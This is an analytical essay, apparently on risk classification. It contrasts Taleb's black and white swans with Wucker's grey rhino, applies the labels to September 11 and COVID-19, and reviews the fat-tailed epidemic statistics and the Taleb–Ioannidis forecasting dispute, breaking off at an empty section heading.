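# Black swans and grey rhinos: classifying catastrophic surprises

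## What black swan, white swan and grey rhino mean

"Black swan" and "grey rhino" are informal names for two kinds of catastrophe. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader and later professor of risk engineering at New York University, gave the black swan its present meaning as an extreme event that lay outside regular expectations and that people afterwards explain as if they could have predicted it. Michele Wucker, a policy analyst and former financial journalist, coined "grey rhino" for a large, highly probable danger in plain view that people still neglect. Bankers, officials and journalists now use both terms, often loosely. Choosing between them implies a judgement about responsibility, because it is hard to blame anyone for not preparing for something nobody could have expected. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) included the page on which Taleb defines his term in its published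 evidence on Britain's handling of the pandemic.

The metaphor is older than Taleb's use of it. The Roman poet Juvenal wrote of a bird as rare as a black swan, and Europeans assumed all swans were white until Dutch sailors saw black ones in Western Australia in 1697. Philosophers later used the bird to illustrate the problem of induction. Even a million white swans cannot prove that all swans are white, since a single black one would refute the statement. In a note to the second edition of his prologue, which his website Fooled by Randomness carries as *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb separates the logical question of whether an exception is possible from his own concern, the outsize part that a few extreme events play in history.

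### Taleb's three conditions

Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, defines a black swan by three conditions: rarity, extreme impact and retrospective predictability. Rarity means that the event is an outlier, beyond regular expectations, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". Retrospective predictability means that once the event has happened, people construct explanations that make it look predictable. The impact may be welcome, as his examples include the spread of the Internet as well as the First World War and the collapse of the Soviet bloc. In a footnote he adds that the failure of a highly expected event to happen is also a black swan.

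The rarity condition combines two tests, whether people regularly expect such an event and whether evidence from the past could have pointed to it. The tests usually agree. They give different answers when good evidence existed but hardly anyone paid attention to it, and those are the cases people argue over. Taleb's examples do not settle which test should prevail. His prologue mentions epidemics in passing among the things that follow black swan dynamics, but thirteen years later he was angry with people who called a pandemic a black swan.

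*Learning to Expect the Unexpected* (Taleb, 2004), an earlier statement of the idea, tied retrospective predictability to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how likely it had looked beforehand. If people find every black swan obvious afterwards, the apparent obviousness of a disaster now is no evidence that it was obvious at the time. Only evidence dated before the event can show whether it was foreseeable. "Foreseeable" is most useful in a narrow sense, meaning that people could have expected an event of that kind from the information available to them beforehand, even if they could not have known the date.

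The British economist John Kay (2020), in *Coronavirus*, places black swans among the "unknown unknowns", at the opposite pole from true randomness. The subtitle of Taleb's book, *The Impact of the Highly Improbable*, may instead lead readers to think that a black swan is an event with a very small probability. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, in *Unknowns, Black Swans and the risk/uncertainty distinction*, discuss possibilities that nobody imagines and that nobody can therefore judge probable or improbable. The difference between an improbable danger and an unimagined one shows on a risk register, the list of dangers that a company or a ministry keeps. If a danger is listed with a one-in-a-thousand chance, the estimate may be badly wrong, but colleagues can challenge it and an insurer can price the risk. They can't do either for a danger that nobody has imagined, because it isn't on the register.

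Taleb argued in *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects of the Office*, a submission to the US House financial services committee, that nobody can measure black swan risks predictively. He argued that the financial system instead needs robustness, the ability to withstand shocks without having predicted them.

### White swans, grey swans and the rhino

Taleb has two other names for the many disasters that do enormous damage but don't meet the rarity condition. One is "white swan", an event that people had reason to expect from what they already knew, however damaging it is. He applied the term to COVID-19 on Bloomberg Television in March 2020. Mothership's *Black Swan author Nassim Taleb says Covid-19 pandemic not Black Swan event* reported that he added that companies and governments had no excuse for being unprepared, but that September 11 "was definitely a black swan". He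 also told *The New Yorker*, in *The Pandemic Isn't a Black Swan*, that he had not meant "black swan" to be a cliché for any bad thing that surprises us.

A grey swan falls between the two. It is a rare, extreme event that people know is possible and can partly model, though they cannot work out its properties completely or calculate them precisely. In the *Glossary* of the 2007 book, Taleb calls it "Mandelbrotian", after the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, and gives earthquakes, blockbuster books and stock market crashes as examples. The boundary between grey and white swans is not sharp, and Taleb himself has hesitated over which side an event falls on.

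As Mothership's article points out, an event that someone can describe in advance has already been conceived of, so it is a grey swan at most. This means nobody can list future black swans.

Wucker objects to this feature. She presented the grey rhino at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in 2013 and made it the title of a book in 2016. In *Move Over, Black Swan*, a talk at the Carnegie Council in New York, Wucker (2016) called it "a big, scary thing coming right at you", which you can choose to act on or not. (The animal is grey because black rhinos and white rhinos are both grey, an obvious fact that their names obscure.) She complained that people see a black swan only in hindsight, and that after a disaster they use the term as a "cop-out". According to GARP, an association of risk managers, she thinks people call too many crises black swans.

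Wucker's idea came from reporting on Argentina's debt. In early 2001, about nine months before the country defaulted, a proposal circulated on Wall Street for creditors to write off roughly 30 per cent of what they were owed. Bankers told Wucker privately that everyone thought it necessary, but that they would lose their jobs if they said so in public. The creditors held out and lost more than 70 per cent. A decade later Greece was in a similar position, but traders and bankers discussed the danger openly, and early in 2012 private creditors agreed to a large restructuring. Wucker wanted to know why the two groups acted differently when both had seen the crisis coming. She later described the stages people pass through between denial and action, and several types of rhino.

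Unlike black swans, grey rhinos can be listed in advance. Wucker's list of June 2016 had five entries: the fragmentation of the European Union, shocks to liquidity in financial markets, political instability in the United States, climate change, and the Middle East. Under the first, she named Britain's possible exit, shortly before Britain voted to leave. This supports the concept only moderately, because she compiled the list from published risk surveys, so its dangers were almost by definition already visible, and an entry as broad as "the Middle East" was very likely to produce some kind of crisis.

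### The turkey and the butcher

Taleb's best-known illustration is a turkey that trusts its experience, adapted from the philosopher Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken. In the version Taleb told the American interviewer Charlie Rose (transcript on My Money Blog), a butcher feeds the turkey for 1,000 days. Every meal confirms to the turkey, and to the economics and risk management departments Taleb gives it, that the butcher loves turkeys. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) places the surprise on day 1,001.

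The turkey's analysts could be competent and still miss the danger. Suppose they treat each day as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of a feeding. Laplace's rule of succession, the textbook formula for that situation, puts the chance of another feeding after *n* feedings in a row at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 1,000 days this is 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9 per cent. The analysts reach this estimate, their highest so far, on the eve of the slaughter. Their arithmetic is correct, but they wrongly assume that every day is like the last. More meals would not reveal the mistake, because the butcher is feeding the bird in order to kill it.

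Taleb had banks in mind. He tells of a friend who bought a package of subprime loans, arguing that thirty years of history showed the trade was safe. Even when the past resembles the future, Taleb points out, a short record provides little information about rare events. Estimating the frequency of an event that happens once in 5,000 days takes at least 15,000 days of data. By September 2008 he put the banking system's losses at over a trillion dollars, more than banks had ever earned.

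The slaughter on day 1,001 is a black swan to the turkey but routine to the butcher, who had scheduled it. Taleb wrote this dependence on the observer into the second edition. In the Fooled by Randomness text, he calls it a severe mistake to look for an "objective Black Swan" that would be the same for all observers, since a black swan results from the limits of somebody's knowledge.

The claim "COVID-19 was a white swan" is incomplete unless the speaker says for whom. When Taleb leaves the observer out, as he did on Bloomberg, he evidently has in mind a competent government or company with access to published knowledge. He is then judging what an observer ought to have known, not just reporting who was surprised. By this standard, the turkey's surprise is excusable because it had no way to learn the butcher's plans. A bank that bought mortgages may have been just as surprised, but it has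 no excuse because it could have examined the mortgages.

The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven built the observer into the definition from the start. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to one's knowledge or beliefs, and he distinguishes three ways in which this can come about:

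- Nobody knew of the danger (an "unknown unknown").
- Others knew of it, but the people making the assessment did not (an "unknown known").
- The assessors knew of it and judged its probability so small that they did not believe it would happen.

The turkey's misfortune is an unknown known. Each kind of surprise needs a different remedy. Robustness is almost the only defence against a danger that nobody has imagined. If other people know about the danger, asking them takes less effort. If assessors have dismissed the danger as negligible, somebody has to review the estimate and the reasons behind it.

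Aven's term is also wider than Taleb's. If assessors considered an event and dismissed it, something in the past did point to it, so it cannot be a black swan on the evidential reading of the rarity condition. Aven would still call it one, because it surprised the assessors. Much of the disagreement over labels comes from this difference in definition, and more facts about an event would not resolve it.

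### Class and instance

An observer may also have known some things about an event but not others. During the Arab Spring, Taleb discussed the uprisings with Richard Herring, a finance professor at the Wharton School, in a conversation that Knowledge at Wharton published. Taleb said they were not a black swan, because people who knew the region well could predict them. He called them "at most" grey swans, or perhaps white ones. Herring agreed that the young population, unemployment and ageing regimes had made turmoil likely, but he doubted that anyone could have predicted that a man setting fire to himself in a Tunisian market would start it.

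Taleb agreed and gave the example of a bridge. An engineer who examines a bridge with poor foundations can say that it is fragile and needs reinforcing, but not which truck will break it, and trying to predict the truck is foolish.

Herring was talking about an instance, a particular event with its own date, place and trigger, while Taleb was talking about the class of events it belongs to. A pandemic is a class, and COVID-19, which began in late 2019, is an instance of it. Foreseeability is a property of classes. So is a base rate, which is how often events of a class have happened in a given period, because a single event has no frequency. The distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction in Taleb's book, where stock market crashes are grey swans in the glossary but the crash of 1987 is one of the black swans in the prologue. People knew a crash was possible but did not foresee that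 particular one on that day in October.

However, a class can be broad or narrow, so a critic can make a disaster look predictable by widening the class, and an official can make it look unforeseeable by adding details. A reasonable check is whether someone who foresaw the class would have known what to do. "A hijacker might force his way into the cockpit" passes, since it leads directly to a stronger door. "Something bad will happen" is foreseeable but fails because it suggests no particular precaution.

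People also make the opposite mistake of learning about one specific event when they should have learned about the class of events it belongs to. Taleb's example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along the German invasion route of the First World War. Hitler's army went around them in the Second World War. Taleb writes that the French had been excellent students of history who learned with too much precision.

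### For whom was September 11 a black swan?

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners and flew two of them into the World Trade Center in New York. Taleb treats the attack as the standard case of a black swan. He writes that if the risk had been "reasonably conceivable" on September 10, the attack would not have happened, because fighter planes would have been circling above the towers and airliners would have had locked bulletproof doors. The attack depended on surprise, unlike his other example, the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. A warning system would have saved lives on the coast without affecting the wave, whereas terrorists who learn of a defence can choose another target. Taleb concedes that with the doors locked, something else might have taken place, though he does not know what.

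He then imagines a courageous and persistent legislator who gets a law passed requiring continuously locked, bulletproof cockpit doors on every aircraft from September 10, 2001. The struggling airlines resent the cost, and their crews resent the inconvenience. The attack never takes place, so the public sees only an expensive and apparently pointless rule. The legislator gets no public recognition and may well be voted out of office, with the pilots' support. He retires believing that he has achieved nothing. In the real history, people won recognition by appearing on television after the disaster. Taleb uses the term "Black Swan ethical problem" in his *Glossary* for this asymmetry between the rewards of those who prevent and those who cure.

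Taleb's story of the legislator is persuasive about how prevention goes unrewarded, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the attack was inconceivable. The legislator acts "just in case" terrorists use planes against the World Trade Center, an idea Taleb himself calls lunacy, but he could have arrived at the same law without imagining that attack. Hijacking was an old and well-documented crime, and a locked cockpit door is a defence against most of it. The story also leaves out a second legislator, who imposes an equally costly rule against a danger that was never coming. Voters would see an expense followed by nothing in both cases, so they could not tell which legislator deserved credit.

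Taleb discussed how much the authorities had conceived of before the attacks in The New York Times (2004) on April 8, the day Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, testified before the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks. *Black Swans* (2004), a post on the blog Thinking as Hobby, summarised parts of his article. In those passages, he accused the inquiry of hindsight distortion and of focusing naively on the details of one past event. He argued that the risk of terrorism had not been as obvious to a reasonable person in government before the attacks as it later seemed. He wanted the commissioners to look for general lessons, because nobody knew where the next black swan would come from.

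The Commission's report, published that July, records warnings that are hard to attribute to hindsight because they date from before the attack. In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counter-terrorism at the White House, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards a target in Washington. In 1999 security analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration considered a suicide hijacking by Osama bin Laden's followers and judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no opportunity to bargain for the release of prisoners. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned his superiors that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. The president's daily intelligence brief of August 6 included an item titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". Ten days later officers in Minnesota detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight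 student whose behaviour had alarmed his instructors. The commissioners nonetheless concluded that the most important failure was one of imagination.

Whether the attack was a black swan depends on the observer. For the passengers and the office workers, it was one in the fullest sense. As Taleb says in his footnote, it was not one for the men who planned it, just as the turkey's slaughter does not surprise the butcher. The aviation analysts of 1999 fit Aven's description of assessors who know of a danger and dismiss it as negligible. They dismissed it because of a stated assumption about what hijackers want, which someone could have questioned. The agent in Phoenix had some information that his colleagues elsewhere lacked, so for much of the government the danger was an unknown known.

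The classification of the September 11 attacks also depends on how broadly they are described. By the summer of 2001, officials in Washington firmly expected al-Qaeda to try to kill Americans, and it had already bombed two US embassies in 1998 and a US warship in 2000. The use of an aircraft as a terrorist weapon was a grey swan, because a few officials had imagined it but none could say how likely it was. As far as the Commission could establish, nobody outside the conspiracy could have foreseen the particular plot, with its four flights and its date. Taleb's "definitely" is right about the plot and about the public, but it is too strong for the US government and the use of aircraft as weapons.

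The record also weakens Taleb's inference that if the attack had been conceivable, it would have been prevented. Officials did conceive of something close to it, and the cockpit doors stayed as they were. Even after someone imagines a danger, analysts can discount the risk, memos can go unread and airlines can object to paying for a defence. Taleb's own legislator faces that objection from the airlines.

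### Two different questions

Taleb sorts events into three kinds of swan by what an observer could have known beforehand, regardless of what anyone did with that knowledge. Wucker's grey rhino is a danger that people could see, and she also looks at how they responded to it.

| Label | Could people have known beforehand? | Did they respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Black swan | No. Nothing in the past pointed to it convincingly. | Not part of the definition |
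| Grey swan | In part. They knew that it was possible and could model it only roughly. | Not part of the definition |
| White swan | Yes. What they already knew gave them reason to expect it. | Not part of the definition |
| Grey rhino | Yes. The danger was highly probable and in plain view. | No, or too little |

One event can therefore be both a white swan and a grey rhino. Argentina's default was. Debt was rising and reserves were falling for anyone to see, which makes it a white swan, and the creditors refused the smaller loss while it was still on offer, which makes it a grey rhino. Had they accepted a write-off in time, as Greece's private creditors later did, the danger would have been just as foreseeable and the charge of neglect would have fallen away. (Wucker's own usage is a little looser here. She also speaks of people who recognise a grey rhino and deal with it, so that for her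 the animal does not vanish as soon as somebody acts.)

An event can be a black swan to one observer and a grey rhino to another, but it cannot be both to the same observer, because nobody can neglect a danger they had no way of seeing. Bankers who kept quiet in early 2001 were ignoring a grey rhino. For an Argentine saver who trusted them and had no other source of information, the same danger may have been a black swan.

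Taleb sometimes moves from what people could have known to what they ought to have done, as when he told Bloomberg that governments had "no excuse" for being unprepared for the pandemic. That criticism assumes that preparation was possible at a cost worth paying and that somebody had a duty to pay it, and calling the pandemic a white swan does not establish either.

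## COVID-19: Taleb's argument that it was a white swan

Taleb's remark on Bloomberg made the white-swan claim famous, but he had been working towards it for more than a decade. His argument combines the history of epidemics with a claim about travel and, from April 2020, statistics on the death tolls of past epidemics. He never forecast that a new coronavirus would appear in Wuhan in late 2019, but by his reasoning the pandemic could be a white swan without such a forecast.

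### A sentence about a virus

In *The Black Swan* Taleb wrote that epidemics would become more acute as people travelled more. A few germs would dominate, and the successful killer would "spread vastly more effectively". Mothership quotes this passage and another, in which he sees risks of "a very strange acute virus spreading throughout the planet". Journalists dated both to 2007, but the second may come from the postscript to the second edition, where he discusses the side effects of globalisation. In the part of the postscript that New Statesman (2010) published, he warned that small cracks in one spot of a closely connected economy would spread through the whole system. Even the second edition appeared nine years before the pandemic.

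The sentence about the virus is worth very little as a forecast because it gives no date, probability, death toll or pathogen. Nobody could have shown Taleb to be wrong if no pandemic had come by 2020, or by 2050. Readers also tend to remember the warnings that came true. In the same book he warned that close ties between banks would make financial crises rarer but far worse. The Decision Science News blog post *Does globalization create interlocking fragility?* credited him for that warning while claiming to be "fully aware of the Nostradamus effect", presumably the habit of reading later events into loose prophecies.

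Taleb's claims about the sentence have varied. According to Mothership, he said that it was a description and never a prediction. *The Pandemic Isn't a Black Swan* nevertheless lists him among the people who had predicted the pandemic, and in a talk for YPO, an association of chief executives, he cited the sentence as a sign that the pandemic was predictable. The claim that it was a description is easier to defend, and the white-swan label requires nothing stronger.

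Taleb's passage goes beyond a general warning by naming a mechanism, travel. That points to a precaution, limiting travel early in an outbreak, which he recommended in January 2020. But the passage adds hardly anything to the public historical record of epidemics, which made pandemics just as foreseeable without it.

### The note of January 26, 2020

Taleb's second warning, *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* (Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, 2020), was far more specific and addressed the new coronavirus itself. He wrote it with Joseph Norman, a data scientist, and Yaneer Bar-Yam, a physicist at the New England Complex Systems Institute, which published the note. By then, China had restricted the movements of tens of millions of people, and doctors had found cases in many other countries.

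Taleb and his co-authors argued that extra connections speed up an epidemic more than proportionally, because an infected traveller can start a new cluster in a city where nobody is looking for one. Estimates based on past pandemics are therefore too low, since they come from a less connected world. Taleb and his co-authors also expected early estimates of the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one case infects, to be too low. Most patients infect few others while a handful of "superspreaders" infect very many, and a small early sample will probably miss the superspreaders. They also pointed out that deaths lag behind diagnoses, which makes a disease look milder at first than it is.

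They concluded from this that practically all the uncertainty made the problem worse, but that is too strong. The note leaves out that doctors also miss mild infections early in an outbreak, which makes a disease look deadlier than it is. They were right to worry about another unknown, whether people without symptoms could pass on the virus. They warned that if so, checking temperatures at ports might not work, and such people did turn out to be contagious.

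Norman and colleagues argued for precaution because a pandemic could cause ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. Humanity will very probably survive any one pandemic, but its chance of surviving every pandemic in a series shrinks towards zero as the series gets longer. If each carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 pandemics and a less than 1 per cent chance of surviving 500. Norman and colleagues therefore rejected ordinary cost-benefit analysis when there is a risk of ruin. Because isolation and contact tracing break down under mass infection, they called for limits on mobility early in an outbreak, when people know least about the pathogen. They wrote that limiting mobility would have a cost, but that failing to do so would "eventually cost everything", if not in this outbreak then in a later one.

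The arithmetic of ruin is correct, but it assumes that the risk stays the same from one pandemic to the next, however much people learn. It also assumes that a pandemic could end humanity, which has no historical precedent. The Black Death killed roughly a third of the world's population, according to figures Taleb later used. COVID-19 spread through a world more connected than ever before, and *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 15 million direct and indirect deaths in 2020 and 2021, or 0.2 per cent of humanity. The case for early travel limits does not depend on a risk of extinction, since an ordinary cost-benefit analysis could justify losing several weeks of travel for a modest chance of preventing millions of deaths.

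The note is good evidence that a careful observer in late January 2020 could see that this outbreak might become a catastrophe, but it is not evidence that anyone could have foreseen it in 2019.

### What he said in March

By the time Taleb spoke to Bloomberg on March 30, the US government had enacted a $2 trillion relief package. AKIpress' *Nassim Taleb* (2020) reports that he called it a bailout for investors and for companies that had drained their cash or borrowed to buy back shares. He added that it was too late for investors to protect themselves, because the worst thing to do with insurance is "try to time it". Taleb had a financial interest in this point, since he was affiliated with Universa Investments, which sells investors protection against crashes. The remark is still sound, because people buy fire insurance knowing that houses burn down but not when their own might.

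In the same interview Taleb recalled his January warning to "kill it in the egg", and complained that governments had refused to spend pennies then and would now spend trillions. He told *The New Yorker* that he had written *The Black Swan* to explain why a networked world needs different business practices and social norms. Bar-Yam told *The Currency*, an Irish business site, that black swans are not predictable, whereas this event was predictable.

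Taleb argues that governments and large companies had reason to expect another pandemic. Epidemics have recurred throughout recorded history, some have killed tens of millions of people, and modern travel lets a new disease spread faster than the old ones did. Governments and companies knew these facts or could easily have learned them. They could not have known the date, but they did not need it in order to prepare. Taleb examined how bad a pandemic they should have expected with Pasquale Cirillo, a statistician at Delft University of Technology.

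### How large can an epidemic get?

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, published in *Nature Physics*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected death tolls for 72 epidemics and pandemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million, which only eight exceeded. The Black Death, which they put at 137.5 million deaths, accounts for almost two fifths of all the deaths in their table. Together with the next three deadliest, the plague of Justinian, the Spanish flu and HIV/AIDS, it accounts for more than four fifths. Without the Black Death, the average would be about 3 million.

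This is what statisticians mean by a fat tail: extreme values are common enough to dominate the total. Deaths from falls off ladders behave differently, because one fall does not cause another and no single accident can noticeably change the national figure. Cirillo and Taleb describe the largest epidemics with a power law:

P(*X* > *x*) ≈ *C* · *x*^(−α)

Here *X* is the death toll of an epidemic, P(*X* > *x*) is the probability that it exceeds some size *x*, and *C* is a constant. The tail exponent α (alpha) sets how fast the probability falls as *x* grows. Multiplying *x* by ten multiplies the probability by 10^(−α). With α = 0.7 this is 0.2, so exceeding a size ten times larger is about 20 per cent as probable. With α = 3 it is 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. The gap widens quickly. Suppose that one epidemic in ten kills more than a million people:

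| Death toll | Probability if α = 0.7 | Probability if α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| More than 10 million | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 100 million | 1 in 250 | 1 in 10 million |

A planner who assumed the right-hand column would ignore a toll of 100 million. One who assumed the middle column could not.

When α is 1 or less, the mean of the distribution is infinite. The mean is the sum of contributions from successive bands of possible tolls: 1 to 10 million, 10 to 100 million, and so on. Tolls in each band are ten times larger than in the band below but only 10^(−α) times as probable, so each band contributes 10^(1−α) times as much to the mean as the one below. With α = 3 that factor is 0.01, so the higher bands add very little. With α = 0.7 it is about 2, so each band adds about twice as much as the one below and the sum grows without limit.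 At α = 1 every band adds the same amount, so the sum is again infinite.

Any average calculated from real data is finite, but under such a distribution it usually comes out too low, jumps when an enormous event occurs, and never settles down. Even when the exponent is slightly above 1, a reliable average can require an impractical amount of data. For α of about 1.13, Taleb estimates that it takes 100 trillion observations to get an average as reliable as that of 30 observations from a bell curve.

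Cirillo and Taleb fitted their curve to roughly a third of the epidemics, those with more than about 200,000 deaths. They estimate the reciprocal of α at 1.62, with a large standard error of 0.52. This makes α about 0.62, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.4 to 1.7, which includes values at which the mean is finite. They acknowledge this in a footnote but reply that the variance would still be infinite and averages still unreliable.

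They also tested the estimate by randomly changing every death toll by up to 20 per cent, and by leaving out up to seven epidemics at a time, running each test 10,000 times. The exponent stayed below 1. But 20 per cent is a small change for records this poor, since their table puts deaths from the Spanish flu anywhere between 17 million and 100 million.

The mean death toll cannot literally be infinite, because no disease can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb call the mean "apparently infinite" and correct for this limit. They stretch the scale of death tolls so that the world's population, 7.7 billion, lies at infinity, fit the curve on the stretched scale and convert the result back. This gives a "shadow mean" of about 7 million deaths per epidemic when they include smaller epidemics. The raw average of 4.9 million is lower because even 2,500 years of history contain too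 few of the rarest and largest events.

Álvaro Corral, a researcher at the Centre de Recerca Matemàtica in Barcelona, doubted that the data could support such strong conclusions. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, found that a log-normal distribution fitted the same 72 epidemics well. In this distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve and the mean is always finite. When he drew 72 artificial epidemics from it, they gave similar results to the real ones on Cirillo and Taleb's tests. The power law fitted comparably well only for the 21 largest epidemics. Its exponent was also unstable, rising from 0.34 as Corral raised the minimum size of the epidemics he included.

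Corral's objection succeeds against the claim that the mean is infinite, but it hardly affects what a government should conclude. With his parameters, and excluding tolls larger than the world's population, the log-normal distribution still has a mean of about 11 million deaths and a median of about 73,000. Under either distribution, the typical epidemic is a bad guide to the worst one, and the average of past tolls is probably too low.

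### Predictable, but not forecastable

Starting in March 2020, Taleb told interviewers that the pandemic was predictable. In July he seemed to contradict himself in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020), which states that forecasting a single number in a fat-tailed domain violates "both common sense and probability theory".

Taleb and his co-authors object to forecasts partly because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, one infection becomes about a million after 60 days, or 20 doublings. If they double every four days, there is time for only 15 doublings, which produce about 33,000 infections. A forecaster who confuses three days with four, an easy mistake in the first weeks, will be wrong by a factor of 32. Uncertainty about the growth rate also raises the expected number of infections. If the two rates are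 equally likely, the expected number is about 540,000, whereas the midpoint of 17.5 doublings gives only about 185,000.

Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, notes that a thin-tailed growth rate can produce a fat-tailed death toll. Let the growth *r* over some period follow an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed, with P(*r* > *s*) = e^(−λ*s*), and let the toll be *X* = e^*r*. Then *X* exceeds *x* exactly when *r* exceeds ln *x*, so P(*X* > *x*) = e^(−λ ln *x*) = *x*^(−λ), which is a power law with α = λ.

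Distinguishing pandemics in general from any particular pandemic removes most of the contradiction. Taleb says governments could expect pandemics to occur, but nobody can forecast how many people a particular one will kill. He and his co-authors write that some events have stable, well-known properties "yet they do not lend themselves to prediction", and complain that readers of *The Black Swan* keep missing this. Their example is the Netherlands, where engineers design dykes for extreme sea levels without knowing when the next flood will come.

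Taleb and colleagues accept that researchers can reliably estimate the probability that a toll will exceed some threshold, even when they cannot estimate the mean. They call such probabilities essentially useless for managing risk, because a forecast that a toll will pass a million leaves open whether it will be 2 million or 200 million. This seems too dismissive, because a health minister deciding whether to stockpile masks would want to know how probable a pandemic is before the masks expire. The tail exponent does not provide that probability, since it describes how large epidemics get once they have killed 1,000 people, not how often they occur. To show that people should have expected a pandemic within any given period, Taleb needs a base rate from another source.

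People who called COVID-19 a black swan were often thinking of this particular pandemic rather than pandemics in general. John Mauldin, an investment writer and a friend of Taleb's, wrote in Mauldin Economics' *The Blacker Swan* that everyone knew pandemics happen but nobody knew in 2019 that one was coming in 2020. Both statements are fair, but if not knowing the date made an event a black swan, nearly every earthquake and bank failure would be one and the term would be useless. Danco (2020), in *Black Swan Events*, thought that plenty of people had seen a pandemic coming, but that hardly anyone had foreseen what would happen to small businesses if they all closed at once. On that view, the same observer could consider the disease a white swan and its economic consequences a black one.

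Taleb's own statistics also make it harder to call the pandemic a white swan. He calls a rare event a grey swan when people can partly model it, which he usually does with a power law, and a very deadly pandemic fits that label rather well. Another pandemic was a white swan for any competent government, but one that killed more than 10 million people was closer to a grey swan, because the historical record showed that it could happen but was not enough to determine its probability. The remark in his prologue that epidemics follow black swan dynamics may be best read as meaning that a few extreme cases dominate their history, which can be true even when nobody has reason to be surprised by the next one.

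### The dispute with Ioannidis

The July paper was a reply to John Ioannidis, a Stanford University epidemiologist known for criticizing unreliable research. On March 17, 2020, Ioannidis had warned in the medical news outlet STAT that governments were making far-reaching decisions without reliable data. In June, he, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner argued that forecasting for COVID-19 had failed. *The system-wide effects of dispatch, response and operational performance*, an article on emergency medical services, reproduces their list of reasons, which includes poor data, wrong assumptions, estimates too sensitive to small changes, lack of expertise, groupthink and selective reporting.

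Later studies support Taleb on how poorly the forecasts performed. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two thirds of the models listed by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did worse than simply assuming that case numbers would stay the same. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examined 9.7 million forecasts by 24 teams. The teams gave ranges that should have contained the true number 95 per cent of the time, but the ranges contained it less than half the time when cases were growing in three major waves.

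Taleb agreed that the forecasts had missed but thought that Ioannidis had drawn the wrong lesson. In a first statement in June, Taleb (2020) wrote that the forecasters would have been wrong "even if they got the prediction right", because policy should not be based on a single number. Ioannidis listed faults that better data and more careful modelling might correct, whereas Taleb argued that the eventual size of a pandemic cannot be forecast, however careful the modelling. The later studies do not settle this disagreement, because they tested forecasts a few weeks ahead. They are evidence against any claim that all forecasting is worthless, since a third of the models beat the naive assumption.

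Taleb and colleagues add that a forecast can change the behaviour it describes. If a modeller predicts mass deaths and people stay at home in response, fewer die and the prediction looks wrong. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* makes the same defence, and says that the most frightening figures assumed no countermeasures. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares such a figure with the final death toll. But a bad modeller can always use it as an excuse, unless he stated beforehand what he expected with countermeasures in place.

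Ioannidis and his co-authors had also compared the risks of the virus with those of driving. They found that in most of the hard-hit places they studied, a person under 65 had about the same daily risk of dying from the virus as from driving between 13 and 101 miles. Taleb and colleagues answered that car accidents are not contagious, whereas an infected person endangers others, who endanger others in turn. A risk that is small for each individual can therefore be very large for a country. They are clearly right about this. The comparison may reassure someone deciding whether to go shopping, but it is no guide to whether a government should slow the epidemic.

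The two sides are more evenly matched on the history of epidemics. Ioannidis and his colleagues accused Cirillo and Taleb of selection bias, since tens of millions of outbreaks must have ended after a couple of deaths and left no trace in the data. Taleb and his colleagues replied that they had defined the class as epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and that anyone who studies extremes must select them. They also drew nine random sets of 30 epidemics from the 72 and got similar exponents each time. This is a good defence of the exponent, but the new coronavirus had not yet killed 1,000 people in late January 2020, so the decision then also depended on how often a new virus gets that far. SARS and MERS, the two earlier outbreaks of dangerous coronaviruses, were the obvious precedents, but each killed fewer than 1,000 people by the figures that Cirillo and Taleb cite, and neither is in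 their table.

The two sides disagree most about what to do while the data are bad. Ioannidis wanted better evidence before governments took drastic steps. Taleb thinks uncertainty is itself a reason to act, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill gets off the plane before takeoff. In June he wrote that any uncertainty should lead to "the most paranoid route". In the July version, he and his co-authors limited this to "some conditions", meaning risks that multiply and threaten a whole system, and admitted that people also make frivolous claims about risk.

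The passenger in Taleb's example loses only a ticket. Taleb's reasoning works well for measures that are about as minor and easy to reverse, and he and his colleagues mostly recommend such measures: quarantine for travellers from far away, fewer of the gatherings at which superspreaders infect many people at once, and face masks. The reasoning is much less convincing for lockdowns, as they partly concede. They call lockdowns "drastic shotgun measures" that can do lasting damage and restrict personal freedom too much, and accept them only briefly, when earlier action was not taken. By the middle of March, when Ioannidis published his article, many countries had largely lost the milder options and already had to choose between a lockdown and an uncontrolled epidemic. His demand for better data was therefore stronger than it would have been in January.

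## COVID-19: what the warnings foretold and what they missed

Taleb's claim that governments had reason to expect a pandemic rests on the history of epidemics. The plans and exercises that officials and their advisers produced before 2020 allow a more direct test, because they show what these people were considering before anyone knew the outcome. Four are especially useful: Britain's Exercise Cygnus (2016), the American exercise Crimson Contagion (2019), a report by an international board in September 2019, and Event 201, a simulation held in New York a month later.

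### What the four warnings described

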